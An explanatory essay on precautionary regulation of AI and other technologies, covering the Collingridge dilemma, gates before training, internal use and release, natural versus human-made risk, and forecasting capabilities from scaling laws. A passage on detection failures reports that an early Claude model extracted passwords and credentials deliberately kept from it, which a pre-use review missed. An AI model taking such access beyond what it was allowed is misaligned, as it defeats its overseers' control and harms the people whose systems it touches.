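# Precautionary regulation of technologies whose capabilities cannot be predicted in advance

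## What it means to gate a technology before its capabilities are known

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. Governments regulate new medicines, pesticides and food additives this way. The usual instrument is a gate, a point that a technology may not pass until its developer meets a stated condition. The condition may be light, such as filing a notice with an agency, or heavy, such as running trials and letting the agency refuse the product based on the results.

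A regulator can gate a technology most easily when it knows what to look for. A drug agency checks whether a new pill damages the liver because earlier pills have damaged livers. Knowing what to check is harder for some technologies because they have abilities that their makers did not foresee. Advanced artificial intelligence is the main current example, because a company can spend months building a system and find out only afterwards what it can do. Here, a capability is anything a system can do, whether or not anyone intended it or has yet seen it.

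### Acting before harm and acting after it

Most products reach the market without passing a gate of this kind. In the European Union, consumers and their associations ordinarily have to show that a product already on sale is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's summary *The precautionary principle*. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are the exceptions. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes prior approval as a reversal of the burden of proof, in which the law treats a product as dangerous until the business does the scientific work to show that it is safe. This reversal matters most when there is little evidence, because a product whose safety is unknown can stay on sale under the ordinary rule but cannot be sold where prior approval is required.

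The alternatives to a gate apply after a technology is released. Regulators can order a recall or stop distribution, and courts can impose liability, making whoever caused the harm pay for it. Liability also has some effect in advance, since a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The choice between a gate and these alternatives therefore depends partly on which makes firms more careful, and with what drawbacks.

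Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that should decide whether to gate a technology or rely on liability. The first is whether the firm or the public authority knows more about the danger. If the firm does, that favours liability, which lets the firm choose its own precautions. The second is whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, since a company has little reason to worry about damages beyond its assets. The third is whether the firm might escape suit, for instance because nobody can trace the injury back to it. The fourth is administrative cost. Gating costs money for every product reviewed, while courts spend money only on the cases that come to them.

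The case for a gate is stronger when harms would be very large or untraceable, and weaker when the regulator knows less than the firm. These criteria are hard to apply to unforeseen capabilities, because the firm may not know about them either.

Recall works only if a product can be taken back. Some AI developers publish their models as "open-weight" files that anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that developers cannot take back such models after release, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily.

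### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

IAI's *It is time for the world to embrace uncertainty*, an essay that draws on the work of the science-policy scholar Andy Stirling, uses "risk" more narrowly than everyday speech does, only for cases in which people know both what could happen and how likely each outcome is. An insurer with decades of records on house fires deals with risk in this sense. Under uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but not the odds. For example, a new pesticide might kill bees, but nobody can yet say how probable that is. Ignorance means not knowing what the possible outcomes are. When manufacturers first put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators, nobody had considered that the chemicals might damage the ozone layer.

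A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Under risk, a regulator can calculate the expected loss from a technology by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results:

$$\text{expected loss} = p_1L_1 + p_2L_2 + \dots + p_nL_n$$

A regulator facing uncertainty doesn't know the probabilities $p$, but can still try a range of values and see how the total changes. Under ignorance, the sum leaves out some possible outcomes, and estimating the listed ones more carefully will not reveal what is missing.

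An unforeseen capability is a case of ignorance, but many AI dangers have been foreseen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Those developers had named the danger and could design tests for it, so their problem was uncertainty. Once somebody thinks of a capability, it is no longer a case of ignorance, and repeated measurement may eventually turn it into something like ordinary risk.

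Misclassifying a case has practical consequences. *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, an essay from the STEPS Centre, Stirling's former research group, points out that simple probabilities can vary widely with the assumptions behind them, which gives interested parties a motive to pick the assumptions that yield the number they want. A precise-looking estimate of the danger from a system whose capabilities are not yet known therefore deserves some suspicion, whether the estimate is high or low.

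The European Commission holds that regulators may invoke the precautionary principle only once they have identified potentially dangerous effects, though scientists need not yet know how likely those effects are. Under a strict reading, the principle does not cover dangers that nobody has described. A regulator who wants to guard against unforeseen capabilities therefore has to base the case on the class of technology, arguing that systems of this kind have produced surprises before.

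### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic account of why timing is so hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could change it easily but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

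A technology becomes harder to control as people build their lives and businesses around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and obstruct controls that everyone can by then see are needed. Collingridge called the result entrenchment. In one of his examples, energy planners who feared shortages forecast generous growth in demand and built power stations to match. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which made the forecasts look right and justified building more stations.

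He also asked which technologies are hardest to change once established, and looked at nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He found that the warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. AI shows some of these signs. By early 2026, companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure to train and run it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the number of users at almost a billion. However, it is technically possible for a company to quickly alter or switch off a model it runs on its own servers, though not copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

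Regulators gate a technology so that they can act early, while change is still easy. At that stage they don't yet know what the technology can do. Unless someone tests it to find out, the gate only postpones the decision.

Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma was flexibility rather than better forecasting. He wanted society to prefer technologies whose mistakes it can discover quickly and correct at low cost, and to keep several options open so that it never depends on one. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma seldom engage with this part of his work. Applied to gates, his answer suggests that a regulator might ask a developer to show that it could withdraw a product that proved unsafe, rather than to show that the product is safe.

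Later critics argued that the contrast between early and late was too simple, and that the middle of the process also deserved attention. AI development has several distinct points in the middle where regulators could place a gate.

### How developers make an AI model, and where a gate can stand

Modern AI models learn their abilities from examples rather than being programmed line by line. The developer first gathers a very large amount of text, images and other data. In "pre-training", the model processes this data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it (the "weights") so that it makes fewer mistakes. In "post-training", the developer refines the model with narrower data and rewards for good answers, typically alternating between training and testing until the model meets its specifications.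 Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, a web browser or a filter for harmful requests. Finally, the company releases the model, often to its own staff first, and continues to update it.

The earliest place for a gate is before training. No capability exists yet, so nothing can leak or cause an accident, and a refusal saves the developer the cost of the run. But the regulator has only plans and inputs to examine, and needs a trigger, a measurable fact that brings a project under the rule. The obvious candidate is the computing power the developer intends to use, although computing power for the initial run has become a less complete guide to what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather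 than from larger models alone.

Regulators could also place a gate before internal use, when the model exists and testers can examine it but the public has no access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that the nuclear, chemical and aviation industries already work under strict rules on handling dangerous products, whether or not those products ever reach a market. AI companies sometimes use their models internally long before release, and they have commercial reasons to keep the best ones to themselves, especially for research on the next generation of AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of release because, through this research, choices that no outsider can inspect shape what the public later receives. The paper also argues that existing law covers this stage incompletely, partly because the line between exempt "research"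 and regulated "deployment" is blurred.

Anthropic, an American AI developer, has voluntarily tried a gate of this kind. In February 2026 it kept an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen sets of tests. The company feared that the model might damage its systems, according to its *System Card* (2026), a published account of the model's testing. It had let staff start using earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory.

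The most familiar place for a gate is before public release, where drug regulators put theirs. Testers can then examine something close to the finished product. By then, the developer has spent most of its money, and its staff may have worked with the model for months, so this gate does not prevent accidents inside the company. The form of release also matters, because a developer can still cut off customers who send requests to a model on its own servers, but it can't do this with users who have downloaded published weights.

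Gating a technology at one stage does not remove the need to gate it at others. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing frontier models (general-purpose models at least as capable as the best existing ones), called for intervention during development, at deployment and when someone enhances a model after deployment. Its reason was that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably, and go unnoticed, at any of these stages.

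### Three ways a capability can surprise

"Unpredictable" covers three different failures, and they do different things to a gate.

In a **forecast failure**, nobody predicted the capability before building the system, but tests reveal it before release. Claude Mythos Preview is a reasonable example. Testing showed a leap in its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. This was only partly a surprise, because early signs in training had suggested that the model had very strong general abilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) still singled out its skill at computer security as striking in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

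In a **detection failure**, the capability is present at release but the tests do not detect it. This happened on a small scale with the same model, at the gate before internal use. The 24-hour review ended with a recommendation to go ahead, and staff only afterwards saw early versions take actions such as extracting passwords and other credentials that the company had deliberately kept from the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the review had not caught the most concerning behaviour.

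In a **post-release change**, the capability arises later, through new tools, further training or new uses. A model that could only answer questions at release can carry out tasks on a computer once someone connects it to a browser and to software that lets it plan.

A forecast failure defeats a pre-training gate that relied on the forecast, but a pre-release gate can still catch the problem. A detection failure is worse for the regulator because the system passes the gate and everyone believes the gate has worked. With post-release change, the testers may have made no mistake, because the capability did not exist when they tested. Any remedy then has to come from monitoring the system in use or testing it again.

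### The argument for withholding

Many proposals to hold back powerful technologies rest on the same short argument. The gravest risks humanity faces exist only because of what people build or do, whereas an asteroid would come regardless. People can withhold what they make, so they should withhold a dangerous technology until someone has shown it to be safe.

One can accept the first step and doubt the second, because "people" are many companies and governments, and one of them may build what another declines to. The conclusion also depends on somebody being able to tell which technologies are dangerous, and nobody can do that when the decision is made if the capabilities are unforeseen. In practice, the rule then has to cover every technology that might be dangerous, including some that would have turned out harmless, and rely on tests to tell them apart.

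## Whether human-made risks are more controllable than natural ones

The argument for withholding dangerous technologies comes mostly from writers on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. The greatest risks to humanity come from human activity, above all from new technology, and not from nature.
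2. People can prevent what people cause.
3. People can therefore prevent the greatest risks at the source, by not building or not releasing the technology.
4. When people can refuse a grave risk, they should refuse it until someone has shown the technology to be safe.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) writes in one sentence that people cause the gravest dangers and that these "can be addressed by human action". Later in the book, he infers the second claim from the first, writing that the human origin of the risks "shows us that human action can address them".

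Bostrom's *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006) makes a looser claim, that existential risk "becomes larger or smaller depending on human action". His example is NASA's survey of large asteroids, which might give enough warning to deflect one with a nuclear charge. This shows that people can reduce some natural risks, but not that they can reduce all the risks they create.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief by Ord, Bostrom and five others, warns that new technologies may be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are rare enough for governments to track. Engineering a virus may take only modest knowledge and equipment by comparison. So someone can believe that the greatest risks are human-made and still doubt that anyone can easily prevent them.

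None of these works recommends holding back every technology that might be dangerous. Ord says he is not arguing against technology, since without it humanity would eventually succumb to an asteroid or some other natural disaster. Risks could also be "addressed" through treaties, safer designs or better defences. Justifying precautionary regulation requires a further premise about how to choose under uncertainty. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein dispute that premise because refusing a technology carries risks too.

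### How large the natural risk can be

The argument that human-made risk is larger starts with an upper limit on natural risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) argues informally that natural hazards are unlikely to destroy humanity in the next hundred years because it has survived them for hundreds of thousands, but that humanity has no record of surviving the threats it is now creating.

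Beckstead and Ord (2014) calculate in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* that if natural causes had a 1 in 500 chance of ending humanity each century, humans would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving the 2,000 centuries they have existed.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked the argument out properly. They assumed that the annual probability of natural extinction, $m$, has stayed constant. The chance of surviving $T$ years is then approximately

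$$P(\text{survival}) = e^{-mT}$$

Suppose the annual extinction rate $m$ were 1 in 14,000. The chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about $e^{-14.3}$, or six in ten million, so either humanity has been extremely lucky or the true rate is lower. The paper sets its threshold at $6.9 \times 10^{-5}$ per year, about 1 in 14,500, at which the chance of having survived is one in a million. A less demanding standard, which rules out any rate that would have given humanity less than a 10% chance of surviving, lowers this ceiling. A longer record also lowers it, for example one that starts from older fossils or from the origin of the genus *Homo*.

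| Survival record | Annual risk that leaves a 10% chance of survival | Annual risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (*Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Each percentage is the chance of the survival record if the rate had a certain value, not the chance that the rate is that high. Calculating the chance that the rate is that high would also require a prior view of which rates were plausible.

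Only survivors can look back at their own history, so a long record may reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to develop the science to study its past. If science arises by chance at a constant rate, however slow, the upper bound on the extinction rate rises by less than a factor of two. This is because, when extinction is frequent, the few species that develop science must have done so quickly, so they would look back on a short record. The bound fails only if science takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years. They consider this implausible, partly because some human groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before the practice became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Extinction rates for other mammals are also consistent with the bound.

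### Why new technologies have no such bound

The same formula is almost useless for recent technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and setting $T = 81$ rules out annual extinction risks above about 1 in 35 by the 10% standard and above about 1 in 6 by the one-in-a-million standard. For an AI model released last month, the formula rules out practically nothing. It also assumes a constant annual risk, but the danger from a technology changes as arsenals grow or models improve.

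The lack of a ceiling does not mean that the risk is high. Showing that takes separate evidence, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge is far more speculative. They point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious ceiling for natural risk.

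But 1962 was an unusually bad year. If no other year since 1945 carried any risk, the same figure averages about 1 in 240,000 a year over those 81 years. That is below the ceilings from the 200,000-year record but above the 1 in 870,000 from the longer one. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also an assumption.

Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, a commentary on his book, he puts natural risks (excluding pandemics) at about 1 in 10,000, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. These account for very little of the total, most of which comes from his judgement of technologies that were still immature when he wrote, including AI and engineered pathogens. He may well be right, but humanity's long survival record supports only the low figure for natural risks.

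### Baum's objection

Even the low estimate of natural risk is open to dispute. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, agrees that hazards such as asteroids are probably about as frequent as ever. But risk also depends on exposure (who is in the way) and vulnerability (how badly they would suffer), and both have changed enormously. A severe solar storm, which hunter-gatherers would have experienced only as bright auroras, could now damage the power grids we rely on to pump water and keep food cold.

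Baum also objects to counting only extinction. The collapse of civilization might do comparable long-term damage, and civilization has existed for only about 10,000 years. With such a short record, the formula's 10% ceiling rises to about 1 in 4,300 a year. Even that gives the record too much weight, because we can infer little from a Bronze Age city about how a global economy would cope.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that modern travel could spread a natural disease much further and that a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. They answer that if human activity pushes a natural risk to more than twice the ceiling, most of that risk is human-made. The disagreement is then partly about labels, and Baum suggests there may be a case for abandoning the distinction between natural and human-made risks.

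Whether a risk is called natural or human-made matters less to the controllability argument than how the damage occurs. If much of the damage from a natural hazard depends on how societies are organised, people can reduce it by storing food, protecting power grids or building refuges. They therefore have some control over natural risks too, which weakens the contrast with human-made ones.

### Preventing a hazard and limiting its effects

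People can decide that a human-made hazard will never exist, which they can't do for natural hazards such as asteroids. This is the best reason for putting a regulatory checkpoint early in a technology's development. However, the choice is available only for a while. Governments can dismantle nuclear warheads, for example, but they can't erase the knowledge of how to build them.

People can also control some natural hazards. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the 20th century. In 1967 the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease, and health workers came to rely on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign had advantages that few others have, since the virus infects only humans and a cheap, stable vaccine already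 existed.

Some smallpox risk remains, and it is now human-made. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold samples of the virus, and somebody might rebuild it from its published genetic sequence. Governments have debated for decades whether to destroy the samples but have not done so.

Asteroid deflection has been a more limited success. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that posed no threat to Earth. The impact shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The test showed that people can change an asteroid's course, but an asteroid that threatened human survival would be much larger. According to Bostrom's 2006 essay, it would have to be considerably more than a kilometre wide.

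Hardly anyone wants to keep natural hazards such as smallpox or asteroids, which is another advantage missing from the argument. Human-made hazards usually come from something people value, such as a product that a company sells or a technology in which a government fears falling behind, so someone is likely to resist their removal.

This resistance varies from one technology to another. In a case study published with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. They think not using it is feasible and perhaps even the default, at least for now. With other risky technologies, they expect short-term benefits and commercial pressure to create strong incentives to go ahead, so the practical task is to steer development. AI is much more like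 these other technologies, given how heavily companies are investing in it.

### One developer and all developers

The number of people who would have to agree to hold back depends on the technology. Ord contrasts nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, with climate change, which results from the choices of everyone in the world. He expects new threats to be more like nuclear weapons, with few actors responsible. That should make control easier, because there are fewer people to persuade.

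His account of the missile crisis shows how little control leaders may have over a human-made risk, even when only a few actors are involved. A Soviet general shot down an American spy plane against Khrushchev's explicit orders. On the submarine B-59, the captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo without authorisation from Moscow. The only reason they didn't fire was that the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused consent.

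When developers are independent of one another, the problem becomes one of arithmetic. Suppose ten companies could each build a dangerous system, and each will hold back with probability 0.95. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Suppose ten companies decide independently whether to go ahead with a technology, and each has a 95% chance of holding back. Each company looks very responsible, yet there is a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. For a 95% chance that all ten hold back, each would need to hold back with a probability of about 99.5%. With fifty companies at 95% each, the chance that all of them hold back falls to about 8%.

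Real decisions are not independent. A law that binds all ten companies makes them all hold back. Under competition, once one company has gone ahead, the others gain less from waiting, so they go ahead too. Developers also misjudge danger. If each goes ahead only when it believes its system is safe, the first to do so will tend to be the one that has most underestimated the risk.

With some technologies, one actor who ignores the restrictions may be enough to cause a disaster. According to the Future of Humanity Institute brief, even a single non-compliant country could pose severe problems. Partial restraint still helps with other technologies, because it leaves fewer dangerous systems in the world and more time to prepare defences.

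Bostrom later took the worst case further in his vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If physics had allowed people to make nuclear explosives at home from common materials, cities might not have survived the discovery.

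The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the world has limited power to prevent crimes, limited means of solving global problems together, and people with many different motives, some of them destructive. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of over half of global output for more than a decade.

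If the hypothesis is true, people could control some human-made risks only with much stronger policing and global governance than exist today. Such powers would themselves be dangerous, and Bostrom's 2006 essay lists a totalitarian world government with ubiquitous surveillance among the possible existential catastrophes. Critics of the hypothesis add that inventions can protect against other inventions, as a quickly made vaccine protects against an engineered virus, so a general slowdown might delay the remedy along with the threat. Nobody can test the hypothesis until someone invents a technology of the kind it describes, but it does show that a risk can be entirely human-made and still be beyond the control of any existing institution.

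### When restraint held and when it failed

Scientists and governments have held back from dangerous or disturbing research several times, with mixed results.

The best-known case concerns recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to let most work resume in laboratories whose containment matched the estimated danger, and to keep deferring the most hazardous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as evidence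 accumulated that the early fears had been exaggerated.

Asilomar worked under favourable conditions. The field was small, many of its members knew each other, and a few public agencies paid for most of the research. Biotechnology companies barely existed. The full pause lasted only about seven months, and the scientists who observed it could expect to resume their experiments. It is also hard to know how much harm they avoided, because the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared.

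Gain-of-function research, which alters a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, was more contentious. Beckstead and Ord describe experiments that modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work helped researchers develop vaccines and monitor wild viruses. Opponents answered that it did little for vaccines, that sequencing natural flu samples took too long for the findings to help monitoring, and that a mutation's effect in one strain is a poor guide to its effect in another.

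In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions. The NIH lifted it in December 2017, and a federal panel began reviewing risky proposals one by one. Withholding money let the government stop work it funded, but officials could only ask private and foreign laboratories to stop theirs. The dispute over the research's benefits and dangers continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

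Restraint has lasted longest for human reproductive cloning. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within days, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in 1998, many countries banned it, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never provided proof, and no birth of a cloned human has been credibly reported since.

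Cloning a person was difficult and unattractive, so the laws against it may not be the only reason it hasn't happened. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs, and the procedure often produces abnormalities. Few people want a clone, most of the public finds the idea repugnant, and a country that bans it gives up almost no wealth or military power.

By 2018 scientists widely agreed that it was too early to create gene-edited babies, but the tools had become cheap and easy to use. That November the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it. The children had already been born when a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

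Restraint in these cases lasted about as long as it required little sacrifice from the people practising it. It was also easier when a few funders could enforce it and when violations were hard to hide. AI developers face stronger temptations to proceed. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading developer announced one. However, training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which are easier to notice than a small biology laboratory. This makes control easier before training, but not after a developer has published the model's weights.

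### Why human-made harm feels worse

People tend to judge harm more severely when humans caused it, which may make the argument for withholding a technology seem stronger than it is. In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* (2011), Rudski, Osei and colleagues gave subjects pairs of mishaps, one natural and one artificial, that did equal harm. In one pair, the subject suffered electrical burns either from lightning striking several feet away or from stepping on a downed power line. Subjects were told that the burns were equally severe. They compared the two mishaps on qualities such as scariness, danger and fairness, and said which they would prefer. They consistently preferred the natural hazards.

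They may have been reacting to the thought that somebody could have prevented the artificial injury, since an electricity company can maintain its lines. But a person can often avoid lightning too, by going indoors. And when people are asked which burn they would rather have, they are comparing two injuries that nobody prevented.

Other experiments suggest that the preference has little to do with control. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, found that people judged the same outcome, such as a number of dead birds, more negatively when humans had caused it. Participants also evaluated nuclear power more negatively than solar power when given identical risk information about both. Both technologies are human-made, so a belief that people can control what they make cannot by itself explain the difference. The researchers attributed it to the feelings each technology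 already aroused. Regulators should therefore be wary of treating public alarm about a human-made risk as a sign that the risk is easy to prevent.

### What the argument supports

Leaving unforeseen capabilities aside, the argument gives a regulator good reason to consider early whether to refuse a technology, while refusal can still keep the hazard from existing. It does not justify a general presumption that human-made risks are easier to control than natural ones. That has to be argued for each technology, based on how many people could build it, whether they could do so unnoticed, and what they would give up by not building it.

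The case for requiring prior approval of frontier AI is strongest while only a few companies can train the most capable models and nobody has published the weights. It weakens as more developers catch up, unless the rules bind them too. It also assumes that someone can identify the dangerous systems during that period.

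## How unpredictable capabilities change the case for control

Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well a new AI model will predict text. They find it much harder to forecast whether the model will manage a particular task, such as breaking into a company's network. Regulators mostly care about such tasks, so they may struggle to identify a dangerous model in advance.

### What scaling laws predict

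A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers measure its average prediction error, called the loss. For each token in a large sample of text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, then average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 90% the loss would be 0.11.

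Loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used a simple version of this "scaling law":

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable weights in the model. Developers estimate the constants $c$ and $\alpha$ from small models, then calculate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. If $\alpha$ were −0.1, each tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about 21%. Similar laws relate loss to the amount of training data and computing power. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) noted that such curves had held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

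Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of any one skill. For example, very little text contains working attacks on software, so a model could become much better at writing them without noticeably changing its average loss.

### The dispute over emergence

Emergence is the appearance of a capability that nobody specifically trained for or forecast. Wei and colleagues defined it more narrowly, as an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They collected dozens of examples in which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

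One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training used about $2 \times 10^{22}$ calculations, when their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about $10^{23}$, five times as much computing, so someone who used the GPT-3 results to predict when LaMDA would improve would have been wrong.

One test measures whether a model understands a word in context. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same kind of design and about eight times the computing power.

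Wei and colleagues saw that scoring might explain some of the jumps. If a test gives no credit for a partly correct answer, a model can improve steadily while its score stays at zero. They checked six tasks and found that loss improved in small models whose scores were flat, but this didn't let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct.

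Schaeffer and colleagues used the scoring explanation to challenge claims of emergent abilities in general. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match with the right answer. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gave full credit if the model ranked the correct option first and none otherwise. Both rules could make a gradual change look sudden.

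"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same model answers in different ways. GPT-3 models seemed to acquire four-digit addition suddenly under an all-or-nothing rule, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong digits instead. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared under a score based on the probability it gave to the right option. The researchers also created new "emergent abilities" in image models by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

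Stanford's institute for human-centred AI suggested that the paper might end the worry about unpredictable large models. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought it had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Later work partly supports both sides. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of attempts to predict large models from small ones, concludes that careful choice of metrics removes some but not all of the irregularity. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, which a pass mark cannot explain. However, these models were small, and a sudden change in vocabulary is very different from acquiring a dangerous skill.

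*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends checking whether a claimed jump in capability still appears under a different metric, with a different way of prompting the model, and when easy and hard questions are scored separately. Many of the jumps reported in 2022 would probably fail at least one of these checks.

For regulation, whether anyone can predict a capability's growth matters more than whether that growth is abrupt. Even a capability that grows smoothly can surprise everyone if nobody was measuring it.

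### Thirty steps that must all succeed

Suppose that an attack on a computer network takes 30 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If a model succeeds at each step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack with probability

$$P = p^{30}$$

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
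| 0.99 | 74% |

Between the first and fourth rows, the model becomes about a fifth more reliable at each step and more than 170 times as likely to finish. A tester who ran 100 attempts with the weaker model would have an 88% chance of seeing no successes, and might reasonably conclude that it could not carry out the attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues described this effect, but here the all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters, just as a burglar who opens four of five locks steals nothing. When only completed attacks cause harm, the regulator should care about the jump in completed attacks, even if the underlying ability improves smoothly.

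The smooth curve is still useful because someone who measures success at each step can anticipate the jump, but they first have to think of the attack and divide it into steps. Real steps also aren't independent. A model that notices its mistakes can try again, which makes success more likely than the formula implies, while one missing skill can block every attempt.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

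*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related performance to loss. Only 18 (39%) improved predictably. The others included many disappointments as well as sudden gains. Performance got worse as models improved, rose and fell, showed no clear trend, was too noisy to interpret, or stayed flat before rising steeply.

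The same task could also look predictable in one study and irregular in another. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one set of experiments and followed a clean curve in another, even though both used some of the same training data. The experiments differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues acknowledged that better techniques might overcome these difficulties.

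Some later methods have done better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from the past performance of many models to predict how accuracy will change. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a conventional curve. But a regulator is worried about the largest error, and a forecaster could achieve that average while being wrong by 60 points on one task and by about one point on each of the other 65. An error of two points is also large when the true success rate is near zero, as in the first rows of the table above.

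Capabilities are also harder to predict from much smaller models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of how often a model would solve problems on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The forecasts were useful when the smaller models had used at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing power. Forecasts based only on models below that level had larger errors.

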